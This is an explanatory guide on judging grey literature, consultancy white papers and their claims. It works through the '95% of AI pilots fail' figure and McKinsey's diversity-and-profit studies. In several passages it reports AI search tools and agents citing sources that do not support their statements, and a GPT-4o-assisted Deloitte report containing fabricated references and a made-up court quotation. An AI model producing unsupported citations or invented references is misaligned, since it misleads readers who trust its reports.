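# How language models should weigh consultancy white papers and grey literature

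## What grey literature is and why its claims are hard to judge

A language model asked about diversity in business may answer that companies with diverse leadership are more successful. Findings like this often come from grey literature, meaning reports that governments, firms, charities and consultancies publish themselves rather than through a journal or commercial publisher. Some of these reports contain careful research that appears nowhere else, and some are advertising. Both kinds appear in models' training data and web search results, and a model can repeat claims from either in the same confident prose.

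A reader can tell very little from the sentence about diverse leadership. "Leadership" could mean the executives who run a company or the board that oversees it. "Diverse" could refer to sex, ethnicity or nationality. "Successful" might mean one year's profit or ten years of share prices. The reader also does not know how many firms the researchers looked at, how large the difference was, or whether anyone else has found it. Taken literally, the sentence is a correlational claim, a statement that two things occur together. Many people will read it as a causal claim that appointing a more diverse team would make a company do better. The best-known reports behind such sentences come from the consultancy McKinsey, and other researchers dispute them.

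### Grey literature and white papers

The usual definition of grey literature comes from two conferences of information specialists. They defined it in Luxembourg in 1997 as material "produced on all levels of government, academics, business and industry", in print or electronic form, that commercial publishers do not control. They added in New York in 2004 that it comes from bodies for which publishing "is not the primary activity". Theses, working papers and conference proceedings usually count, so a good deal of academic work is grey too.

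The older and more common definition of grey literature covers only how a document reached the public and doesn't mention quality. In *Towards a Prague Definition of Grey Literature* (2011), Schöpfel asked 108 people, mostly information specialists, what a definition should cover. About 81% rated how a document is distributed as important, and 56% rated quality as important. Schöpfel proposed a new definition with a modest quality threshold, requiring a document to be good enough for a library or repository to keep.

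A white paper is a kind of grey literature in which an organisation describes a problem and presents its own view or product as the answer. The British government gave the name to policy documents in the early twentieth century, and governments still use white papers to present plans before they legislate. Since the 1990s companies have also used them for marketing, often to attract customers who want help with the problem described. A consultancy's survey report is a white paper in this sense only if it leads up to a recommendation.

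### Compared with a journal article

Four safeguards help outsiders check a journal article: review by other researchers before publication, access to the data, a stated method, and the journal's obligation to correct errors. Grey literature ranges from documents with most of these safeguards to documents with none. The table shows the usual safeguards, but some documents have more or fewer.

| Document | Outside review | Data open to checking | Stated method | Duty to correct |
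|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| UK official statistics | Oversight by a regulator | As far as confidentiality allows | Yes | Yes |
| Technical report or working paper | Varies | Varies | Usually, often in detail | Depends on the institution |
| Consultancy report | Rarely | Rarely | Often brief | No general duty |
| Marketing white paper | No | Rarely | Often missing | No general duty |

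Some grey literature, such as official statistics, must meet strict standards. In the UK, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics* requires producers to explain their methods, describe possible bias, and estimate error where they can. They must also make the statistics reproducible, keep ministers' statements out of the release, and publish corrections as soon as possible with a clear account of what changed. The current edition also sets expectations for anyone who uses figures in public, including in press releases and blogs, according to the regulator's announcement, *OSR launches a refreshed Code of Practice for Statistics*.

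Journals often fall short of their own standards. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the results of 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 from the same data. Only 24% of the papers had data available. Of the 143 datasets assessed, about 54% gave precisely the published results, and about 74% gave results that were at least close. Papers did better where the journal required data sharing. Journals can also be slow to correct papers. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, tells them to issue retraction notices as soon as possible. Its chair told Retraction Watch, in *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, that the committee had recently revised that guidance partly over worries about delay but mainly because of "systematic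 problems with the peer review process". The missing safeguards are a reason to check a consultancy report more closely, but publication in a journal does not guarantee that a paper is reliable.

### Why consultancies publish research

Consultancies give most of this research away, although it can be expensive to produce. Consulting Magazine's *It's the Thought That Counts* (2006) reports that firms invest in publications only if the resulting business leads and market awareness are worth more than the cost. It put the cost of writing and promoting a single book at up to $1 million.

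Reputation matters so much here because advice is hard to inspect before buying it. A drug company or an engineering firm can point to its products. A client who is no expert can hardly judge a consultancy's work, so the firm has to signal quality in some other way, and Harvey, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *The tensions of defining and developing thought leadership within knowledge-intensive firms*, argue that published research is one such signal. They also cite a survey in which three-quarters of chief marketing officers complained that their firm worried too much about seeming negative or critical to say anything meaningful. If that is right, unwelcome findings will tend to drop out before publication. (The survey is itself grey literature, and has reached a journal's pages by citation.)

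The research also helps consultancies enter new sectors and countries. Kipping's *Consulting Think Tanks* describes how their research institutes call staff "research fellows" and hire well-known academics as advisers, which lends the firms' later proposals some legitimacy. Kipping credits some of the institutes with useful work on gender equality, and does not think the results must be bad.

Consultancies also have access to data that academics often lack, such as client records and surveys of senior managers, which can answer questions that public data cannot. This data is valuable because it is confidential, but confidentiality also gives the firm a reason to withhold it. Outsiders then have only the firm's own description of what it found.

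### From a correlation to a cause

A few statistical ideas come up when judging a claim like the one about diverse leadership, and an invented survey of 200 firms can illustrate most of them. Half the firms have a diverse executive team. Of those 100 firms, 60 earn a profit margin above 10%, compared with 40 of the other 100.

That 20-point gap is a correlation, meaning the two things occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated. Researchers often express a correlation as a number, r, which is 0.2 here. The scale runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship.

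A confounder is a third factor that influences both things and makes them move together. Suppose that 80 of the 100 diverse firms are large, compared with 40 of the other 100. Suppose also that 70% of large firms and 20% of small firms earn the high margin, whoever runs them. The diverse group then has 60 high-margin firms, 56 large and 4 small, while the other group has 40, 28 large and 12 small. Size produces the entire gap, since diversity makes no difference among firms of the same size.

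Reverse causation could produce the same table. Suppose that five years ago none of the 200 firms had a diverse team, and 100 of them already earned high margins. Since then, 60 of those 100 have recruited a more diverse team, perhaps because they could afford a wider search, but only 40 of the 100 less profitable firms have. Margins have not changed. A survey today would find that 60 of the 100 diverse firms earn high margins, compared with 40 of the 100 others.

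How a sample is selected can create a gap where none exists. A hypothetical population of 400 firms has 100 in each of four groups: diverse with high margins, diverse with low margins, not diverse with high margins, and not diverse with low margins. Diversity and margins are therefore unrelated. A consultancy sends out a questionnaire, and 60 firms reply from the first group, which has the most to be proud of, and 40 from each of the others. Among the firms that reply, 60% of the diverse ones have high margins (60 of 100), compared with 50% of the rest (40 of 80).

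Statistical significance deals with a different worry, that the gap is due to chance. If every firm in the original survey had an even chance of a high margin whatever its leadership, a gap of 20 points or more in either direction would occur about six times in a thousand. Researchers usually call a result significant when this probability, the p-value, is below 5 in 100, and this result is well below that. With only 20 firms in each group, 12 with high margins in one and 8 in the other, a gap that large would occur about one time in four, so it would not be significant.

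A confidence interval shows how precisely the sample estimates the size of the gap. If researchers drew many such samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. The interval runs from about 6 to 34 points for the 200 firms and from about −10 to 50 for the 40 firms, so the smaller sample doesn't rule out that diverse firms do worse. Neither the p-value nor the interval can show what caused the gap, because both would be exactly the same whether company size explained all of it or diversity really did raise profits.

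A replication tests the same question again with independent evidence. Suppose a second team surveys 200 other firms and finds 52 high-margin firms in the diverse group and 48 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more often than not, so the second survey gives the first little support. Even published findings often fail to replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate findings from 164 journal papers, of which about 49% succeeded, meaning they gave a significant result in the original direction. The median r fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A failed replication does not prove the first study wrong, since the second study may have missed a real effect or differed in an important way.

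When the original data are unavailable, researchers sometimes have to settle for a quasi-replication, which repeats a study's method on different data. If the consultancy will not name its 200 firms, a second team could apply the same definitions to 500 listed companies. Suppose that team finds high margins at 130 of 250 diverse firms and 125 of 250 others, a gap of 2 percentage points. This would be a good reason to doubt that the pattern holds among listed companies in general, but it would not show whether the consultancy calculated its own result correctly, because the original firms may have been different.

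### Hedges and calibration

A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the certainty of a claim or narrows its scope. "Diverse leadership may go with higher profits" lowers the certainty. "In a survey of 200 firms, those with diverse executive teams more often had margins above 10%" narrows the scope. The second is far more useful because readers can see what was compared, and it makes no claim about causes.

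A hedge is the right strength when it is well calibrated, meaning that how sure the statement sounds matches how often such statements prove right. If a model describes 100 claims as 90% likely and about 90 are true, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 are true, it is overconfident. A model can also be underconfident. If it attaches "this might possibly be true" to 100 claims and 95 are right, it misleads readers about how reliable those claims are.

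### Two routes into a model's answer

Reports first reach a model through training, when it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Most reports are PDFs. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs*, which introduces a training dataset made from PDFs, reports that they make up only about 0.6% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training text, but are typically long and dense. The PDF Association puts the dataset at about 475 million documents. Extracting clean text from a PDF is difficult, and a footnote is easily separated from the sentence it qualifies because it sits several lines below it on the page.

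Even if the footnote survives, the model may not connect the claim with the document it came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, point out that standard training neglects attribution. The model learns which words follow others but isn't required to remember where it saw them. The researchers tried adding an identifier to each training document and then teaching the model to cite it, which worked reasonably well on a collection of made-up biographies. Without similar training, a model can state that diverse companies earn more without being able to recall reliably whose finding that was.

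The second route is search. Software looks up documents related to the user's question and gives their text to the model, which writes an answer with links. The links are a real improvement, but a report's caveats can still be lost. The search may turn up a press release or a news story instead of the report, or the software may pass on a few passages and leave out the appendix on methods. The model then condenses what remains into a sentence or two. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search tools, also found that the tools often cited an irrelevant source even when they had a supporting one. Khalifa and colleagues note that there is no guarantee a model relied on the documents it retrieved rather than on what it learned in training.

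*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined the wording of such answers, using 11,000 real search queries. Tentative words like "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text when GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, answered from memory. The share was 1.5% when the model used web search, and 1.0% in the AI summaries that Google shows above its results. These figures don't establish that search removes caveats. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, and GPT-4o-mini's answers grew longer with search, so the number of tentative words per answer stayed at roughly two. The study also compared systems with each other, not answers with their sources, so it cannot show how many of a report's own hedges were lost.

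Google produced this kind of summary for 84% of the business queries in the study, compared with 58% of queries overall. Few readers check the sources. In research by the Pew Research Center that Huang and colleagues cite, people clicked on a source inside the AI summary in only 1% of visits.

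## Tracing a claim back to its original source

Because so few users open the sources themselves, a model should check a claim before repeating it. For a claim from a white paper or a survey report, this takes five steps:

1. Find the original source, the document in which the finding first appeared. News stories usually link to it or give its title. If they don't, a search for the exact figure and the publisher's name may turn it up.
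2. Open it in full, including the notes, the method and any appendix.
3. Find the passage that contains the claim and compare the wording. Check what the researchers counted, how they defined the outcome, and whether they claimed a cause.
4. Check the date and look for later versions. The publisher may have corrected, replaced or withdrawn the report.
5. Count everything that repeats the report as one piece of evidence.

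A search on a popular claim can return little except repetitions of it, and repetition alone can sway a model. Ten news stories about one survey contain one survey's worth of evidence, unless a reporter gathered something new, for instance by contacting other companies. When several pages share an unusual figure and the same sample size, they probably share a source. If the model can't find the original source, it can still mention the claim, but it should tell the user so.

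### The 95% of AI pilots that fail

In August 2025 several news sites reported that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. The claim comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease et al., 2025), a 26-page report from Project NANDA, an MIT Media Lab group that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

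The 95% figure is easiest to understand from a chart of how far organisations got with generative AI tools built for a particular task. Out of every 100 organisations, 60 had investigated such a tool, 20 had piloted one, and 5 had successfully implemented one. The other 95 include 40 that never investigated these tools and 40 that investigated them but never ran a pilot. Only 15 ran a pilot and failed to implement the tool, so on these figures the failure rate among organisations that ran a pilot was 75%, not 95%. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT did much better, with 50 organisations in 100 piloting one and 40 implementing one.

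These numbers are also rough. Challapally and colleagues call them "directionally accurate" and warn that they come from individual interviews and that sample sizes vary. It is unclear from the report whether the 5% is a share of the 52 organisations interviewed. If it is, it amounts to two or three organisations.

The report has two definitions of success. In a note to the chart, a tool counts as successfully implemented if users or executives remarked on its "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success requires deployment beyond the pilot with measurable results, and the researchers measure financial return six months after the pilot. They concede that six months may be too short for complex systems.

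The wording had already begun to shift in the executive summary, which opens with the claim that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return". Two sentences later, the claim is that 5% of pilots "are extracting millions in value". A pilot that earned a company $200,000 would have produced a return, but it would not be among the 5%.

The famous headline came from Fortune's finance newsletter on 18 August, where Estrada's *MIT report* (2025) described the successful 5% as pilots that achieve "rapid revenue acceleration". That definition isn't in the report, though it may have come from Estrada's interview with the lead author. By the next day, Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) had changed "pilots" to "investments". A week after the Fortune headline, Redmond Channel Partner published *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments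 Translate into ROI* (2025).

| Where | What the 95% or 5% counts | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Report, opening of the summary | Organisations | Any return |
| Report, two sentences later | Pilots | Millions in value |
| Report, chart | Organisations, for task-specific tools | A marked and sustained effect, according to users or executives |
| Estrada, 18 August | Pilots | Rapid revenue growth |
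| Virtualization Review, headline, 19 August | Investments | Not defined |
| Redmond Channel Partner, headline, 25 August | Investments | Return on investment |

Other details changed too. Estrada gives the sample as 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees, but a copy of the report on the website of the law firm Webber Wentzel lists 52 and 153. The newsletter may have relied on a different version, or one set of numbers may be wrong. Estrada also writes that AI tools built in-house succeed "one-third as often" as those bought from vendors. The report's figures are about 33% and 67%, so in-house tools succeed about half as often. The article leaves out the researchers' warning that companies that buy may differ from companies that build, so the gap doesn't prove buying works better. A second story, from Fortune (2025), called the report a "sweeping new MIT study", although the report's notes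 page describes the findings as preliminary.

All four articles draw on the same interviews and survey, so they count as one piece of evidence. The research ran from January to June 2025, so it can't show how companies fare with the AI tools of late 2026.

### What a citation should tell the reader

A good citation gives the publisher, the kind of document, the year, and who paid for the work as well as a link, because readers learn very little from a link alone.

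"MIT" is too broad as the publisher of the NANDA report, which carries a disclaimer that the views are those of its authors and reviewers alone. "Study" is too vague for the kind of document. It is a set of preliminary findings, and also a white paper, because it presents NANDA's own framework as part of the solution. It names no funder, and a citation should mention that, since readers may otherwise assume that nobody with an interest paid. A model could write:

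Project NANDA, an MIT group that develops infrastructure for AI agents, estimated in a preliminary report from July 2025 that about 5% of organisations had successfully implemented a task-specific generative AI tool. The estimate comes from interviews, and the report doesn't list a funder.

This is longer than "MIT found that 95% of AI pilots fail", but a reader can judge it without opening the link.

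### References that do not exist

Reports sometimes cite documents that don't exist. In July 2025 the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report for which it had paid Deloitte A$440,000 (about US$290,000). According to Newsday (2025), the report cited nonexistent academic papers and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors when checking the citations. In October, Paoli (2025) reported that Deloitte had agreed to refund part of the fee.

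The department has since put a corrected version online. Willison (2025) quotes the new file's note that it replaces the report of 4 July. A model trained on the July file could keep repeating the false references, which is one reason to look for later versions.

In the new version, Deloitte also disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to help prepare the report. BusinessNow.mt reports that more than a dozen references were fake, but Deloitte maintained that correcting them did not affect the findings or recommendations. That isn't very reassuring, because references that can be removed without changing a finding weren't supporting it.

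In November, Fortune (2025) reported a second case, in which a Deloitte report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador contained fabricated research. Two cases can't establish how common the problem is, because people discover such references only by looking them up. A model should look up any reference it takes from a report before passing it on, and leave out those it can't find.

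### How often AI citations support the claim

Deep research agents already do part of this work. They are language model systems that search the web, read many pages and write reports with citations. Several audits have tested whether those citations are accurate.

*DeepTRACE* put 303 questions to nine AI search tools and deep research agents in August 2025. It split each answer into single statements and used GPT-5 to judge whether each listed source supported each statement. Citation accuracy, the share of citations whose source supported the statement, was between 40% and 80% for most systems and 31% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. The share of statements that no listed source supported ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's. The ranking deserves some caution because GPT-5 graded its own answers as well as its competitors', and its verdicts on support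 agreed only moderately with human annotators' (r = 0.62).

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models, most of them newer. The researchers work at PwC, which is itself a consultancy. For every citation they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence. A few of the results:

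| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| OSS-120B | 84% | 69% | 24% |

A user who clicks on a few links will usually find working pages on the right subject. This can be falsely reassuring, because for many of these models the linked page supports the facts it is cited for only about half the time.

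When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches and page visits, from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. The scoring method may explain part of the drop. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a model that cited sparingly could lose marks for sentences the citation wasn't meant to cover. The researchers tested only two models this way, and both have successors.

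### Why a credible website is not enough

Judging a claim by the reputation of the website it appears on would be much quicker than tracing it to its source. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) provides the best evidence on how far this works. It covers 55,393 trending searches run in March and April 2026, and Google showed an AI summary for 7,583 of them. It scores the websites from 0 to 1, based on expert and public ratings of news sites' credibility.

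The websites cited in the summaries had an average score of 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the ordinary results on the first page. This is partly because half of the first-page links led to platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, compared with 14% of the citations. The top link, which people are most likely to click, averaged 0.777, compared with 0.740 for the websites cited in summaries for the same searches. The averages exclude the many websites that had no score.

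Xu and colleagues also broke the summaries into 98,020 separate claims, compared each with the cited pages, and found 11% unsupported. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other on 1.4%. The real figure for unsupported claims could be as low as about 5%, because the researchers did not read cited social media pages, which may have supported some of them. They report that the accuracy of the claims was largely independent of the credibility of the sources.

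A credibility score describes a publisher's general record, not how a model used one of its pages. Even a faithful summary of a reputable page can be wrong about the underlying research. For example, Estrada's article in Fortune, an established business magazine, fully supports the sentence "95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing", but that sentence misdescribes the figures in the NANDA chart.

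More detailed ratings of web pages have the same gap. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rated 3,996 sources that 12 systems returned for 100 questions, using eight measures: relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, clear ownership, an accountable author, the authority of the domain, and a clear layout. None of these covers whether a page is the original source of a claim, so a recent, well-sourced news story by a named journalist could score very well while repeating a figure incorrectly. GPT-5 came first with 89 points out of 100, ahead of ordinary Google search with 80, although Google's results were slightly more relevant. A language model produced the ratings, and the researchers had calibrated it on only 45 pages graded by hand. One of the researchers works at GenseeAI, whose search tool came third.

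Some cited pages may not have a human author. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classed about 16% of the sources the chatbots cited as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and as the researchers point out, AI-generated text isn't necessarily poor. But a page that a model wrote from other pages repeats their claims without adding evidence.

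### Abstracts and documents that models cannot open

Models often have only a paper's abstract, because the rest is behind a paywall. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, rate how strongly articles from eight journals stated their main result in different sections. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section, where researchers usually discuss the limits of their work. The sections differed little in the humanities and social science journals. All eight journals come from one publisher, and Thelwall did not test whether models that read only abstracts give more confident answers.

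Executive summaries may well have the same problem. In the NANDA report, the 95% figure is on page 3 and the warning about "directionally accurate" numbers is on page 6.

Access can greatly affect what a model finds. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five AI tools to find 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. The tools found between 7 and 42. When the researchers logged two of them in to a university library, one found 82 articles instead of 42 and the other found 79 instead of 15. Besides paywalls, the obstacles included a society's website that blocked an automated tool even though most of its articles were free to read, and some older articles that existed only as scanned images.

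A model can also read carelessly when it has the full text. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 articles and asked which ones dealt with the Spanish plume in substance. The tools found all 18 that did, but they also included 40% to 79% of the 84 that mentioned it only in passing. A model tracing a statistic could likewise mistake a report that mentions the figure for the one that produced it, and cite the wrong report. When a model can't open the original source, it should name the document it did read, such as an abstract or a news story, so that the user knows the claim is second-hand.

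## Establishing what a report measured: the McKinsey diversity studies

A model that has the original source open still has to work out what the researchers measured. Six questions cover most of it:

- Which companies or people did they study?
- How did they choose them?
- What did they measure, and how?
- When did they measure it?
- What did they compare?
- Can outsiders check the data?

McKinsey's reports on diversity and profit contain most of the details needed to establish what they measured, but these are scattered over footnotes, chart notes and a method section at the back. McKinsey published *Why Diversity Matters* in 2015, *Delivering Through Diversity* in 2018 and *Diversity Wins* in 2020. The fourth edition, *Diversity Matters Even More* (2023), has a chart that lists the samples and profit years for all four.

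| Edition | Companies (women) | Companies (ethnicity) | Year of diversity data | Years of profit data | Gap for women | Gap for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 383 | 363 | 2014 | 2010–13 | 15% | 35% |
| 2018 | 985 | 586 | 2017 | 2011–15 | 21% | 33% |
| 2020 | 1,039 | 533 | 2019 | 2014–18 | 25% | 36% |
| 2023 | 1,265 | 590 | 2022 | 2017–21 | 39% | 39% |

The last two columns compare companies in the top quartile for diversity with those in the bottom quartile. In the 2015 edition, for example, companies in the top quartile for women were 15% more likely than those in the bottom quartile to have profits above the median for their industry and region.

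The figures in the table are for executive teams, and McKinsey reports separate results for boards. In 2020 it found a significant association between profits and the share of women on boards, but none for boards' ethnic diversity. In 2023 it found significant associations for both, with gaps of 27% for women and 13% for ethnicity. McKinsey suggests that a larger sample may explain the new result for ethnicity.

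### Which companies

McKinsey introduces the 2023 edition as its largest dataset yet, with 1,265 companies in 23 countries. That is the sample for the result on women. The result on ethnicity comes from 590 companies, barely more than in 2018, in eight countries (Brazil, Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, South Africa, the UK and the US). McKinsey left out the other countries because they lacked reliable data or a consistent definition of ethnicity. If a model writes that "a study of 1,265 companies" linked ethnic diversity to profit, it more than doubles the real sample.

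McKinsey doesn't explain in its method section where its list of companies came from. The companies are large and publicly listed, and each had to have complete financial data and figures for women on its executive team. McKinsey collected the diversity data from websites in September and October 2022, so companies that had collapsed by then are missing. If those companies were unusually diverse or uniform, leaving them out would distort the comparison.

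The four samples also overlap. For the 2020 edition, McKinsey took the companies from 2018 that still had data and added some from Denmark, Norway and Sweden. It built the 2023 sample on the 2020 one in the same way. The first two editions also both include profits from 2011 to 2013. McKinsey describes the business case as consistent over time, but overlapping samples are bound to give more similar results than separate ones would.

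Each company decides who belongs to its executive team. The team usually consists of the chief executive and up to two levels below, but McKinsey also counts vice-presidents if the company lists them as part of the team. One company's team may therefore be much larger and more junior than another's.

### How the diversity score works

For women, McKinsey uses the percentage of the team. For ethnicity it adapts an index that economists use to measure how concentrated a market is. The calculation starts with the share of the team in each ethnic group. Squaring the shares and adding them up gives a number H. With N possible groups, the score is:

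score = 1 − (H − 1/N) ÷ (1 − 1/N)

A team whose members all belong to one group scores 0, and a team spread evenly over every group scores 1.

A team of ten might have eight people from one group and one each from two others. The shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so H is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. McKinsey listed eight groups in the 2015 edition, so 1/N is 0.125. The score is then 1 − 0.535 ÷ 0.875, or about 0.39.

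The score depends on the number of groups. From 2018 McKinsey used five groups for US companies, which would give the same ten people a score of 0.425. A rise from one edition to the next could come partly from the change in categories.

The score also ignores which group is which. Green and Hand (2024), in *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited*, point out that a team with the same ethnic mix as the US population gets the same score as one with the proportions reversed, so that Native Americans hold 61% of the posts and white people 1%. (They put this score at 0.77, but their own formula gives 0.71, an error that doesn't affect the argument.) So "more diverse" in the McKinsey reports means more evenly spread over the listed groups, not necessarily more representative of the population or with a larger share of people from minorities.

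For the 2015 edition, McKinsey's researchers assigned executives to groups based on their photos and names. Green and Hand used the same method in their own study and expect it to count too many people as white.

### Percentage points, "more likely" and profits

The best-known comparison in the dispute is the US result from the 2015 edition, which covers 186 large companies in the US and Canada. McKinsey ranked them by diversity score, took the top and bottom quartiles, and checked whether each company's EBIT margin (earnings before interest and taxes as a share of revenue) was above the median for its industry.

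In the top quartile, 61% of companies beat the median, compared with 41% in the bottom quartile. The gap is 20 percentage points, but since 20 is 49% of 41, it is also correct to say that companies in the top quartile were 49% more likely to beat the median. McKinsey prefers to emphasise the relative figure, which sounds much larger. In 2018, its headline figure for a worldwide gap of 15 points (59% against 44%) was 33%.

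You can't convert the relative figure into percentage points without the original percentages, which the 2023 chart of headline results omits. A gap of 39% could mean 57% against 41%, which is 16 points, or 25% against 18%, which is 7. The first pair is much closer to what you would expect, because about half of all companies must be above the median.

Readers can easily mistake "39% more likely to outperform" for "39% more profitable". McKinsey comes close to this mistake in the text of the 2023 edition, which gives companies in the top quartile for ethnicity "an average 27 percent financial advantage over others". According to the chart it refers to, these companies were 27% more likely than those in the other three quartiles to have above-median profits. This measure doesn't reflect how far a company is above the median, so one that beats it by a tenth of a percentage point counts the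 same as one that beats it by ten points.

The 2023 edition also reports that companies in the bottom quartile for both women and ethnicity were 66% less likely to outperform, up from 27% in 2020, and McKinsey comments that a lack of diversity "may be getting more expensive". This figure needs similar care because the chart doesn't give the number of companies in the group. It can't be more than about a quarter of the 590 with ethnicity data, and is probably much smaller. The same chart shows that companies in the top quartile for both were only 9% more likely to outperform, less than the advantage for women alone (18%) or ethnicity alone (27%).

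### Past profits and present diversity

For the 2015 edition, McKinsey used profits from 2010 to 2013 and executive teams from 2014. The US result therefore means that companies with more diverse teams in 2014 had more often earned above-median margins in the previous four years, although "more likely to outperform" sounds like a forecast. In their short note *Does Diversity Deliver Better Firm Financial Performance*, Hand and Green (2021) praise McKinsey's "remarkable job collecting data" but object that the business case for diversity is about future profits, which these comparisons don't cover.

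In every edition, McKinsey used financial results from before it collected the diversity data. It explains that audited accounts take time to appear, so it averages results from the previous five years. The exact years need checking, because the 2023 edition's method section gives 2017 to 2021 but the note to one chart gives 2018 to 2022.

In a box in the 2023 edition, McKinsey describes four further analyses that line up the dates differently:

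| Analysis | Diversity data | Profit data |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Average of 2017, 2019 and 2022 | 2017–22 |
| Midpoint | Average of 2017 and 2019 | Not stated separately |
| Level | 2022 | 2018–22 |
| Forward-looking | 2017 | 2017–22 |

The forward-looking analysis is the most interesting because it measures diversity at the start of the period. McKinsey reports a strong correlation in all four analyses and says the results for executive teams and for women on boards were significant in each. But it prints no figures for any of them, not even the size of the gap. A model can report that McKinsey ran these checks, but it cannot judge the results.

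### Green and Hand's attempt to repeat the study

Green and Hand, both accounting professors, asked McKinsey for its datasets. McKinsey declined, citing internal policies on client-related data, and wouldn't release even the names of the companies. The names alone would have been very useful, since the diversity data came from public websites and listed companies publish their accounts.

Green and Hand therefore settled for a quasi-replication, applying McKinsey's method to companies that anyone can identify. They chose the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, as it stood at the end of 2019, and found 7,246 named executives at 497 of the companies. In mid-2020 one of them classified the executives by photo and name, using McKinsey's eight groups. They measured profits by average EBIT margins from 2015 to 2019, so the profit data predate the diversity data, as in McKinsey's studies.

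In the top quartile for ethnic diversity, 54.0% of companies had margins above their industry's median, compared with 51.2% in the bottom quartile. The 2.8-point gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.65). With five ethnic groups instead of eight, the gap reversed, with 51.3% in the top quartile and 52.5% in the bottom.

They also tried several ways of finding a relationship that this comparison might have missed:

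- The average margin, relative to the industry median, was 1.9% in the top quartile and 0.8% in the bottom one. The difference was not significant.
- Across all the companies, the correlation between the diversity score and the margin was 0.02.
- They repeated the tests with sales growth, gross margin, return on assets, return on equity and total shareholder return, which combines dividends with the change in share price.

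Of the 40 tests, 37 were insignificant, one was significantly positive and two were significantly negative. If there were no relationship, about two of 40 independent tests would be significant by chance. These tests aren't independent, because they use the same companies and related measures, but three significant results would still not be surprising.

Besides using a different set of companies, the repeat covers later years and sorts companies into 12 industries instead of McKinsey's seven, which changes the median each company has to beat. It also tests ethnic diversity only in the US, and Green and Hand say they make no comment on McKinsey's findings for other countries.

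Their own data isn't open yet either. The journal, Econ Journal Watch, normally requires authors to post data and code immediately, but it made an exception because the data came from research still in progress. They offer both on reasonable request and promise to post them by 31 December 2026. Their work is still much easier to check than McKinsey's, because anyone can look up which companies were in the S&P 500 and collect the data again.

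### What the failed repeat shows

Whether a gap of 20 points in one study contradicts a gap of 2.8 points in another depends on how precise the two estimates are.

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to the next. McKinsey doesn't give the number of companies in each quartile, so Green and Hand assume 47, about a quarter of 186. The standard error of McKinsey's gap is then:

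√(0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 47 + 0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 47) ≈ 0.10, or 10 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Green and Hand had 124 companies in their top quartile and 127 in the bottom one (all the companies that scored zero), so their estimate is more precise.

| | Top quartile | Bottom quartile | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
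| McKinsey, 2015, US result | 61% | 41% | 20 points | 10 points | about 0 to 40 |
| Green and Hand | 54.0% | 51.2% | 2.8 points | 6 points | about −10 to +15 |

The two gaps differ by about 17 points. The standard error of that difference is √(10² + 6²), or nearly 12 points, so the estimates are about one and a half standard errors apart. If the true gap were the same in both studies, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in seven, so the two results do not contradict each other statistically. This calculation treats the samples as separate, although many companies are probably in both. Allowing for the overlap might make the difference somewhat less likely to be chance, but nobody can work out by how much without McKinsey's list of companies.

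A true gap of 5 or 10 points is compatible with both studies. A gap of 20 points is outside Green and Hand's interval, so the size of McKinsey's original figure looks doubtful for the S&P 500. A gap of zero fits Green and Hand's result well and is at the edge of McKinsey's interval.

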